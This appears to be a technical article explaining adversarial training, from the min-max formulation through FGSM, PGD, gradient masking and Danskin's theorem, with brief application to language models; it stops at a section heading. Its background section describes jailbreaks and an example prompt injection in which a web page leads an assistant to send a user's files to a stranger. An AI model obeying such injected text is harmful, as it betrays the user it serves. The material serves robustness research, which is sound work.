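# The saddle-point formulation of adversarial training and its transfer from vision to language models

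## Adversarial examples, min-max training and language models: the background

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. It alters each training example to increase the current model's error as much as possible within preset limits, then fits the model to the altered examples. Researchers usually write this as a min-max problem, in which an attacker maximizes the error and a trainer minimizes that maximum. They developed the method on image classifiers, mostly between 2014 and 2018, and later applied it to language models.

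### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a photograph up or down by 0.007 on the scale used inside GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. This shift matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so a person sees no difference. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" and the altered one "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes cases with more at stake, in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into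 oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

A language model's input is a text called the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give help it learned in training to refuse. For example, a chatbot that has learned to refuse requests for help with building a weapon may help if the user wraps the request in a piece of fiction or appends an odd-looking string of characters to it. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes a model follow instructions it should ignore. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, and the assistant sends them. Vassilev and colleagues likewise separate direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injection.

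Researchers score these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each try at a forbidden request had an independent 10 percent chance of working, an attacker with one try per request would succeed on about 10 percent of requests, and an attacker with fifty tries per request would succeed on more than 99 percent.

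Most of the difficulties described later arise because text, unlike an image, can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model handles text in tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes with those vectors from then on. An image consists of numbers from the start, so adding 0.007 to a pixel still gives an image, but adding 0.007 to every number in the embedding of "cat" gives a vector that almost certainly belongs to no token, so nobody could type it.

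### The formula, term by term

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is on a given example. For classifiers, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. A gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that can be changed. The trainer computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss, while the attacker computes it with respect to the input and changes the input to raise the loss, either in one step (FGSM) or in many small ones (PGD).

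Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two together in the form that became standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ when it receives the input $x$ changed by $\delta$ and the right answer is $y$.
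- $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation set, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. In the usual image setting it contains every change that moves no pixel by more than some small $\varepsilon$.
- $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$ is the inner maximization: for this model and this example, find the allowed change that makes the loss largest. This is the attack.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages that worst loss over examples drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The result is the robust loss.
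- $\min_\theta$ is the outer minimization: choose the parameters that make the robust loss as small as possible. This is the training.

Adversarial training looks for the parameters that minimize the worst loss an allowed change to the input can cause, averaged over the data. Removing the maximum from the formula leaves ordinary training, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows by placing the two formulas side by side.

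The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate change for each example. Liang and colleagues note that, on a finite training set, the average of these separate maxima equals a single maximum of the average over all the changes jointly, because each change affects only its own term. An attacker who had to use the same change on every input would be weaker, and the maximum would then be outside the average.

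The formula is attractive because a small value guarantees robustness. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for all allowed changes, no allowed change fools the model, including changes that nobody has invented yet. With cross-entropy, a loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the model gives the correct label more than half of the probability and so classifies the example correctly. An average robust loss of 0.07 therefore leaves at most about one example in ten open to attack, since a larger share would push the average above 0.07.

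For a jailbreak, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, $\delta$ is an edit to the prompt, and $L$ measures how improbable the refusal has become. The plus sign in $x + \delta$ then means applying the edit to the prompt, and is literal addition only if the attack adds vectors to embeddings.

### Two models and three inputs

Suppose there are two candidate models and the attacker can present one example unchanged, with a change $\delta_1$, or with a change $\delta_2$. The entries are losses.

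| | $x$ | $x+\delta_1$ | $x+\delta_2$ | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Model A has a lower loss on the unchanged input and a lower average loss over all three inputs. Model B has a lower worst-case loss, 1.2 against 2.0, so B is the min-max choice, even though its loss on the unchanged input is nine times as large as A's. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether anyone is attacking the model.

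### Wald and robust optimization

Statisticians faced the choice between the last two columns long before neural networks existed. Loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules go back to a paper Abraham Wald published in 1939, according to the University of St Andrews' biography *Abraham Wald*. Wald (1950) gave the general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions*. One of his examples is a factory lot with an unknown proportion of defective units. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so an inspector must accept or reject the lot based on a sample. Each decision rule has an expected loss, which Wald called the risk, for each possible proportion of defectives. If the inspector knows how often each proportion occurs, the sensible rule minimizes the average risk weighted by those frequencies. Wald called this a Bayes solution. If the frequencies do not exist or are unknown, he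 thought it reasonable in general to minimize the largest risk instead, which is the minimax solution. He also showed that the whole problem can be treated as a zero-sum game between two players, although opinions differ on how much the minimax principle owes to John von Neumann's 1928 paper, according to a memoir hosted by the University of St Andrews.

Robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, applies the same idea by choosing the decision that does best under the worst values that uncertain data may take within a given set. The website *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* gives Wald's model a key role in robust optimization, and Mądry and colleagues, who present adversarial training as robust optimization, trace their formula back to Wald. The match is not exact, because the statistician in Wald's theory could choose from a very wide class of decision rules, including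 randomized ones, while a trainer of neural networks must settle on one network of a given architecture. This restriction matters for the name of the formula.

### Why "saddle point" is a customary name

Mądry and colleagues call their formula a saddle point problem. A saddle point, strictly, is a pair of choices, one model and one attack, from which neither side gains by moving alone. As Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, explain, at such a point the order of play makes no difference:

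$$\min_\theta \max_\delta L = \max_\delta \min_\theta L$$

The table above has no saddle point. If the trainer moves first, the lowest worst-case loss it can guarantee is 1.2. If the attacker moves first, the trainer can answer $x$ with A (0.1), $\delta_1$ with A (0.3) and $\delta_2$ with B (0.9), so the attacker gets at most 0.9. The best responses form a cycle, since the attacker answers B with $\delta_1$, the trainer answers $\delta_1$ with A, the attacker answers A with $\delta_2$, and the trainer answers $\delta_2$ with B.

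Sion's minimax theorem guarantees that the min-max and max-min values are equal when the loss is convex in the trainer's choice and concave in the attacker's, and both choose from convex, compact sets. Neural networks satisfy neither the convexity nor the concavity condition. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives $\sin(x+y)$ as a simple example of a function without a saddle point, because whoever moves second can always bring it to 1 if maximizing or −1 if minimizing.

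The two values are equal again if the trainer may randomize. In the table, a trainer who uses A 15 percent of the time and B otherwise faces an expected loss of at most 1.065, and an attacker who plays $\delta_1$ 55 percent of the time and $\delta_2$ otherwise can guarantee exactly 1.065. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved a general version for bounded losses under mild conditions. They also built an example in which an attacker can make either of two classifiers err every time, but choosing between the two by coin flip cuts the error to three quarters. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) establishes equality in a different way, by allowing the classifier to be any measurable division of the input space rather than a network.

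The min-max problem is customarily called a saddle-point problem, but it may not have a saddle point when the classifier is a single neural network. Whether it does is an open question in general. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) proves a minimax result for unrestricted classifiers and calls a version restricted to neural networks a challenging problem. Gidel and colleagues obtained an approximate equilibrium for some games between networks, but their theorem needs a payoff that is linear in what each network represents, and cross-entropy is not linear in a classifier's output.

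This mostly does not matter for training. Jin and colleagues observe that adversarial training is a sequential game in which the trainer commits to a model and the attacker, who can inspect it, responds. Such a game has a solution whenever the loss is continuous and the sets of choices are compact. But the gap between 0.9 and 1.2 does matter when the attacks are fixed in advance. A trainer who prepares against a fixed set of attacks is playing the easier game, in which the attacker moves first, and will overrate the model. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues were already regenerating their adversarial examples against the current version of the model.

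### Four assumptions

The saddle-point formula defines a goal. For a model trained toward that goal to resist real attacks, four further assumptions must hold, and each has failed at some point in the history that follows.

1. The perturbation set describes the real attacker. The guarantee covers $\mathcal{S}$ and nothing outside it. Mądry and colleagues used small changes per pixel as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and named better notions of perceptual similarity as work still to do. Liang and colleagues found that different search algorithms, losses and distance measures produce visibly different perturbations, some concentrated on a few pixels and some spread over many, and warned that a network trained on one pattern may resist only that pattern. For language the difficulty is greater. A jailbreaker can rephrase, switch to another language or spread a request over several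 messages, and it is hard to say what set contains all of that.

2. The inner search comes close to the maximum. Suppose the search in the example never tries $\delta_2$. It then finds a worst loss of 0.3 for A and 1.2 for B, and the trainer picks A, whose true worst loss is 2.0. A weak search thus does double harm: it selects the wrong model and makes that model look safe. Liang and colleagues report that practitioners commonly stop the search early. Mądry and colleagues had argued from experiments that gradient searches started from many different points end at similar losses, though they granted that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

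3. The gradient at the attack found lowers the robust loss. Training does not compare finished models as the table does. It takes the attack it has found, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves the parameters a little. Let $p$ be the probability of using A in the randomized mixture, and treat it as the parameter to train. At $p = 0.5$ the expected losses are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.45. A search that stops at $\delta_1$ yields a gradient in favour of more A, and every increase of 0.1 in $p$ lowers the loss at $\delta_1$ by 0.09 while raising the robust loss by 0.11. Even a perfect search leaves the size of the step to get right: from $p = 0$, where $\delta_1$ really is the worst change, a step to 0.15 lowers the robust loss from 1.2 to 1.065, but a step to 0.5 raises it to 1.45. The usual justification for the update is Danskin's theorem, which concerns exact maximizers.

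4. The loss being maximized stands for the failure that matters. What the trainer cares about is a wrong label or a harmful answer, and a yes-or-no outcome has no useful slope, so training uses a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity in its place. The two can disagree. Say one change to an image leaves the correct label with probability 0.45 and its two rivals with 0.30 and 0.25: the classification is still right, and the cross-entropy is 0.80. Another change leaves the correct label with 0.48 and one rival with 0.51: the classification is wrong, and the cross-entropy is only 0.73. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would keep the change that failed and discard the one that worked. In a language model the surrogate is often the probability of particular words, such as a compliant opening, whereas the harm lies in the whole answer, and a model can open with "Certainly" and go on to write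 nothing of any use.

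## From one-step attacks to PGD training, 2014 to 2018

In 2013 the inner maximization was too slow to use in training. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples for neural networks, found them with a general-purpose optimizer called L-BFGS, which would have had to run again for every image at every training update. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a formula that needs a single gradient. This made adversarial training practical, but networks trained on the examples it produced often had little resistance to other attacks.

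### One step along the sign of the gradient

Mathematicians call the usual perturbation set for images, where each number may move independently by up to $\varepsilon$, an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Near $x$, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

The attacker can't affect the first term, so only the sum matters. Each $\delta_i$ appears in just one term of the sum, so the attacker can maximize term by term, choosing $+\varepsilon$ where the slope $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

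$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Under the approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to input $i$. If three inputs have slopes 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inputs change by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise is 0.08.

Images have far more inputs than that. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. If the slopes average 0.01 in size and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the predicted rise in loss is about 0.96, which would cut the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to about 0.34. Goodfellow and colleagues used this accumulation of tiny changes to explain why adversarial examples exist. Even a linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs,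 so adversarial examples do not require the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which earlier guesses had blamed.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact maximum. The loss depends on one weighted sum of the inputs and always rises as that sum moves toward the wrong class, so the change that moves the sum furthest in that direction also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on unchanged digits and 99 percent on FGSM digits at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a deep network, how close FGSM comes to the maximum depends on how well the linear approximation fits the loss.

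They then trained a deeper network, giving equal weight to the loss on unchanged digits and the loss on their FGSM versions. Its error on FGSM digits was 17.9 percent, against 89.4 percent for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Two networks trained with random noise of the same size, each with a different kind, still misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent of FGSM digits, because random changes mostly cancel each other in the sum above. Adversarial training also slightly reduced error on unchanged digits, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, and Goodfellow and colleagues presented it partly as a way to reduce overfitting. However, the 17.9 percent error was measured against the same one-step attack used in training.

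### The min-max papers of 2015

Goodfellow and colleagues had remarked that their procedure could be seen as minimizing a worst-case error. In November 2015, two groups started from that view and wrote down the min-max objective for a finite training set: Huang, Xu and colleagues in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban in *Understanding Adversarial Training*.

Both groups approximated the maximum with one linear step. Shaham and colleagues called the exact maximum intractable in general and alternated one ascent step on the input with one descent step on the parameters, which they expected to take about twice as long as ordinary training. Their derivation also covers other limits on the perturbation. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the best linear step follows the gradient itself. If the limit is on the total change summed over pixels,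 the best step changes only the pixel whose gradient is largest in magnitude, and Shaham and colleagues made an MNIST network misread some digits by altering one pixel.

The reported gains were large. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,712 altered CIFAR-10 images that their original network always misclassified, and the network they retrained with the $\ell_\infty$ attack classified 65 percent of them correctly. Huang and colleagues used a limit on Euclidean length and raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 42.0 to 76.0 percent. But in the same test, a network with ordinary training plus batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to stabilize training, scored 74.7 percent. Batch normalization was not designed as a defence, so a more likely explanation for this score is that the one-step test was too weak to separate robust networks from others.

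Mądry and colleagues later pointed to a clearer sign of trouble, the 70 percent accuracy that Shaham and colleagues had reported at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. When pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then be right on more than about one in ten images from ten equally common classes. The attack used to measure the 70 percent must therefore have missed allowed perturbations that would have caused more errors.

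### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on batches with half of the images replaced by attacked versions. They drew a new $\varepsilon$ for each image because a network trained at one fixed $\varepsilon$ became robust only at that value.

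When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 88.7 percent of attacked images correctly at $\varepsilon = 8$ (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale), but only 76.6 percent of clean ones. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the *true* label, so the pattern of pluses and minuses it adds to the image depends on the right answer, and a one-step attack produces patterns regular enough for a network to recognize. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They counted a label as leaked when the network classified an image correctly after an attack that used the true label but wrongly after one that did not. They re-examined the MNIST network of 2014 and found that it leaked too, but on only 79 of 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

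Kurakin and colleagues eliminated label leaking by training on an attack that does not use the true label. It takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained this way classified 73.9 percent of these adversarial images correctly at $\varepsilon = 16$, against 29.5 percent for an ordinary network, and lost only 0.8 points of accuracy on clean images. Little of the robustness carried over to attacks of many small steps. Against a multi-step version of the same attack, at the same $\varepsilon$, the adversarially trained network was 1.5 percent accurate and the ordinary one 0.7 percent. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, without benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary, and found it somewhat reassuring that multi-step examples made on one network rarely fooled another.

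### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training fails even without leaking. Training on FGSM replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the FGSM point:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\big]$$

A flexible network can make this small by having a low loss everywhere in the ball, which is the aim, or by having a loss surface so curved near $x$ that the gradient there leads the attack to a harmless point.

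Suppose the input is a single number, which the attacker may move by up to 1 in either direction. The loss is 0.1 at $x$, 3 at the right end of the range, and 0.2 at the left end. The slope at $x$ is positive, so FGSM moves right and reaches a loss of 3. If a change in the parameters puts a tiny dip in the curve just to the right of $x$, the slope at $x$ becomes negative and FGSM moves left. The training loss falls from 3 to 0.2, even though the point with loss 3 is still there. Researchers call this gradient masking because the model's gradients point attacks that rely on them in the wrong direction, while adversarial examples remain.

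Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of gradient masking in the adversarially trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. The one-step attack reached 19 percent of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7 percent on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so a flatter loss surface did not explain the difference. Perturbations computed from the trained network were also weaker against other networks, so one-step training had made the attack itself less effective.

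Transferred attacks gave the clearest evidence. The trained network misclassified 26.6 percent of one-step examples computed directly on it and 36.3 percent of those computed on a different network, Inception v4. An attacker without access to the model thus did better than one who had all its parameters. That can't happen if the direct attack is near the maximum, because a transferred change belongs to the same perturbation set and can do no more damage than the worst change in it. The 2014 network had shown a smaller gap in the same direction, with 19.6 percent error on transferred examples and 17.9 percent on examples computed on the network itself.

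A small random step exposes the masking with less computation. In the one-number example, an attacker who first moves slightly to the right gets past the dip, finds a positive slope and continues to the end of the range. Tramèr and colleagues used half of $\varepsilon$ for a random step and the other half for a gradient step, which raised the trained network's error from 26.6 to 64.8 percent. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3 percent, so for this network a random first step worked better than one that followed the local gradient.

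Adding the random step to training didn't fix the problem in their MNIST test. A network trained on this attack was more than 90 percent accurate against it but only 18.0 percent accurate against a 20-step attack (later one-step methods return to this combination). They proposed drawing some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, whose gradients training can't distort. This reduced the error of a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, from 34.5 to 27.0 percent under the worst of 20 transferred attacks. Multi-step attacks computed directly on the network still worked about as well as before, so the method protects mainly against attackers who can't see the model.

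### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max objective and paid for a longer inner search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step in small increments:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, that means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, so a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 14 without the projection, which limits the change to 8. Because the attack computes a new gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss surface more accurately than a single step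 can.

Each search starts at a random point in the ball. In the one-number example, almost any start to the right of $x$ leads to the point with loss 3, and any start to the left leads to a loss of 0.2. One search therefore succeeds about half the time, and ten searches all fail about once in a thousand. In training, Mądry and colleagues ran only one search per image, since each image comes up again in later passes with a new starting point. They used Danskin's theorem to justify the parameter update that follows the search. With 7 attack steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

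The inner problem isn't concave, so PGD may stop at a local maximum far below the best one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range without outliers for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles near 90 degrees between them, so the searches had found many separate maxima of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD. If so, a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

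The experiment supports that conjecture better than it supports any claim about the true maximum. Even 100,000 starts explore very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. A region that covers 99 percent of the allowed range in every coordinate makes up about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the ball's volume, so random starts would almost certainly miss it, along with any high maximum that gradient paths reach only from inside it. Mądry and colleagues compared their position to that of cryptographers, who assume an adversary with limited computing power.

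### Capacity

Training against a strong attack doesn't help if the network can't fit the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues illustrated this with points on a plane. A straight line may separate two classes of points but still cut through the squares of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more. On MNIST, they started with a network that had 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell. This may partly explain why Kurakin and colleagues saw no benefit from multi-step training on ImageNet, a harder task, though nobody tested that directly.

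Increasing network size helped less on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues made a residual network ten times as wide and trained both versions with PGD. Accuracy on unchanged images rose from 79.4 to 87.3 percent, but accuracy under a 20-step attack rose only from 43.7 to 45.8 percent.

The wide network's full results, as percentages of correct answers at $\varepsilon = 8$ for an attacker with access to its parameters, were these:

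| Trained on | Unchanged images | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Testing only with FGSM would favour the FGSM-trained network over the PGD-trained one by 39 points, but PGD defeats the FGSM-trained network on every image, a slightly worse result than that of the network with no defence. The FGSM-trained network also scores higher on FGSM images than on unchanged ones, which is label leaking again. The random step that exposed masking on ImageNet does not expose it here, since accuracy drops only from 95.1 to 95.0 percent. Mądry and colleagues added that FGSM can be a reasonable training attack when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the loss is then often close to linear within the ball.

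Accuracy on MNIST was higher, at 89.3 percent under the strongest attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but MNIST is unusually easy because its digits are nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues showed that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that their own network did something close to this. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each compared pixels with a threshold. This shortcut does not work on photographs, so the 45.8 percent on CIFAR-10 is a better measure of what PGD training achieved.

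### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Every attack described so far returns some allowed change $\hat\delta$, and the loss at that change can't exceed the maximum. The loss that training actually lowers is therefore

$$L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)\;=\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;-\;\text{gap}(\theta,x),\qquad \text{gap}\ge 0$$

where the gap is the amount by which the search falls short. Training can reduce the left side by lowering the maximum, which makes the model more robust, or by widening the gap, which makes the attack worse. The training loss looks the same either way. The gap depends on $\theta$, so an attack that works well on an ordinary network may stop working on the network that training produces. This is what happened to the one-step attack on ImageNet.

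A stronger attack helps because it finds a loss closer to the true worst case, which leaves the model less room to lower its training loss without becoming robust. A dip in the loss surface next to $x$ can defeat FGSM, but defeating PGD would require most paths from most starting points to miss the high-loss examples near $x$. That is harder to bring about, though the formula doesn't rule it out. A falling training loss is therefore never enough to show robustness, and the trainer has to test the finished model with attacks stronger than the one used in training.

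Certified training instead computes a provable upper bound on the maximum loss and adjusts the parameters to lower that bound. If the bound is small, the maximum is small too. In the one-number example, a valid bound might be 3.5. Hiding the point with loss 3 from an attacker would not bring a valid bound below 3, so masking does not help the model meet the training objective.

However, the bounds may be very loose. Suppose part of a network makes two copies of a number between −1 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each copy must allow for any value between −2 and 2. Such errors can accumulate over many layers, so a network may be robust without a useful certificate, and training may reduce accuracy merely to tighten the bound. Tramèr and colleagues noted that three groups had certified robustness to small perturbations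 on MNIST by early 2018, but judged that strong formal guarantees at the scale of ImageNet appeared out of reach. In logistic regression, FGSM is exact, so the lower and upper bounds coincide and there is no need to choose between them.

### The same mistake in testing

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the real figure, because an attack can miss errors that exist. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network scored 95.6 percent under FGSM, but the same network scored 93.2 under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8 under 100 steps, 90.4 under 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3 under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

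Many defences of the period did far worse when tested more carefully. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) lists the three forms they identified. Gradients may be shattered, for example by a step in the computation that has no useful slope. They may be stochastic because the defence adds randomness, or they may vanish or explode on the way back through the network. Thermometer encoding shatters gradients by turning each pixel's brightness into a row of zeros and ones, so a very small change in brightness usually alters nothing and the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences by running the real network forwards, then replacing the step that had no useful slope with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. *Target Training Does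 Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) counted adversarial training among the few defences still undefeated.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues gave the same warning in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). Researchers chose the attack, step size and number of steps for testing their own defences, so a badly tuned attack could make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, one of which uses no gradients, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that it is widely considered the most reliable benchmark. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The comparison that exposed masking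 in 2017 has also become a routine check. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, screens models for large differences between the results of attacks with access to the model's internals and those without it.

PGD training holds up reasonably well under AutoAttack, the tougher test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a fairly small network trained with 10-step PGD keeps 46.95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Mądry and colleagues measured a similar 45.8 percent on a different network with a weaker attack, so their figure was not mainly due to gradient masking.

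Progress since then has been substantial but incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists at this $\varepsilon$, which lets an attacker shift each pixel by up to 3 percent of its range. The models, which date from 2018 to 2024, average 53.44 percent accuracy under attack. The best reaches 75.28 percent under attack and 93.6 percent on unchanged images, compared with 99.5 percent on unchanged images for the leading ordinary classifier. Part of that difference comes from architecture, but the robust models still average 7.6 points lower on unchanged images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

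## What Danskin's theorem does and does not justify, 1967 to 2023

PGD training finds an attack, holds it fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked input. But the robust loss is the maximum loss over all allowed attacks, and the worst attack can change when the parameters do, so it isn't obvious that the update lowers the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues cited Danskin's theorem in support of the update. The theorem justifies the update when there is exactly one worst attack and the search finds that attack, but someone training a deep network can't count on either condition.

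### The theorem

For a single training example, let $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the loss when the input $x$ is changed by $\delta$, and let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}g(\theta,\delta)$ be the largest loss over the allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. John Danskin studied functions like $\phi$ in a 1967 book on max-min problems. His theorem has two main conditions.

- The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ is compact. For a set of vectors this means closed and bounded, as the $\ell_\infty$ ball is. A continuous loss then reaches its maximum somewhere in the set, so a worst attack exists. (A finite set, such as all prompts up to a given length, is compact too.)
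- For every fixed $\delta$ the loss has a gradient in $\theta$, and this gradient varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

The result concerns the directional derivative $\phi'(\theta;h)$, the rate at which the worst loss changes as the parameters start to move in the direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ contains every attack that maximizes the loss at $\theta$. The slope of the worst-case loss in the direction $h$ is the largest slope the loss has in that direction under any of these attacks.

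After a small step, the new maximum is at least the loss of any attack that was worst before the step, so $\phi$ rises at least as fast as the loss at each of those attacks. The two conditions imply that, after a very small step, the new worst attack is close to one of the old ones and the loss has nearly the same slope at both, so $\phi$ can't rise faster than the fastest-rising loss among the old worst attacks.

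If there is only one worst attack $\delta^*$, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

and the trainer may treat the attack as fixed. Take $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, with one parameter and changes between −2 and 2. At $\theta=1$ the worst attack is $\delta=1$, with a loss of 0.5. If $\theta$ moves to 1.1, the worst attack moves to 1.1 as well and the worst loss becomes 0.605. Holding the attack at 1 gives 0.6. The difference of 0.005 shrinks with the square of the step, so it does not affect the slope.

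Papers on adversarial training often quote this last formula without the condition that the maximizer be unique. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) omits the condition, though it notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. If there are several maximizers, $\phi$ may have no gradient. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), a paper on image generators trained against a second network, points out that Danskin's assumptions in general guarantee only directional derivatives. It instead uses a theorem by the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, assuming that both gradients exist and then showing that they agree.

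### The corollary of 2017

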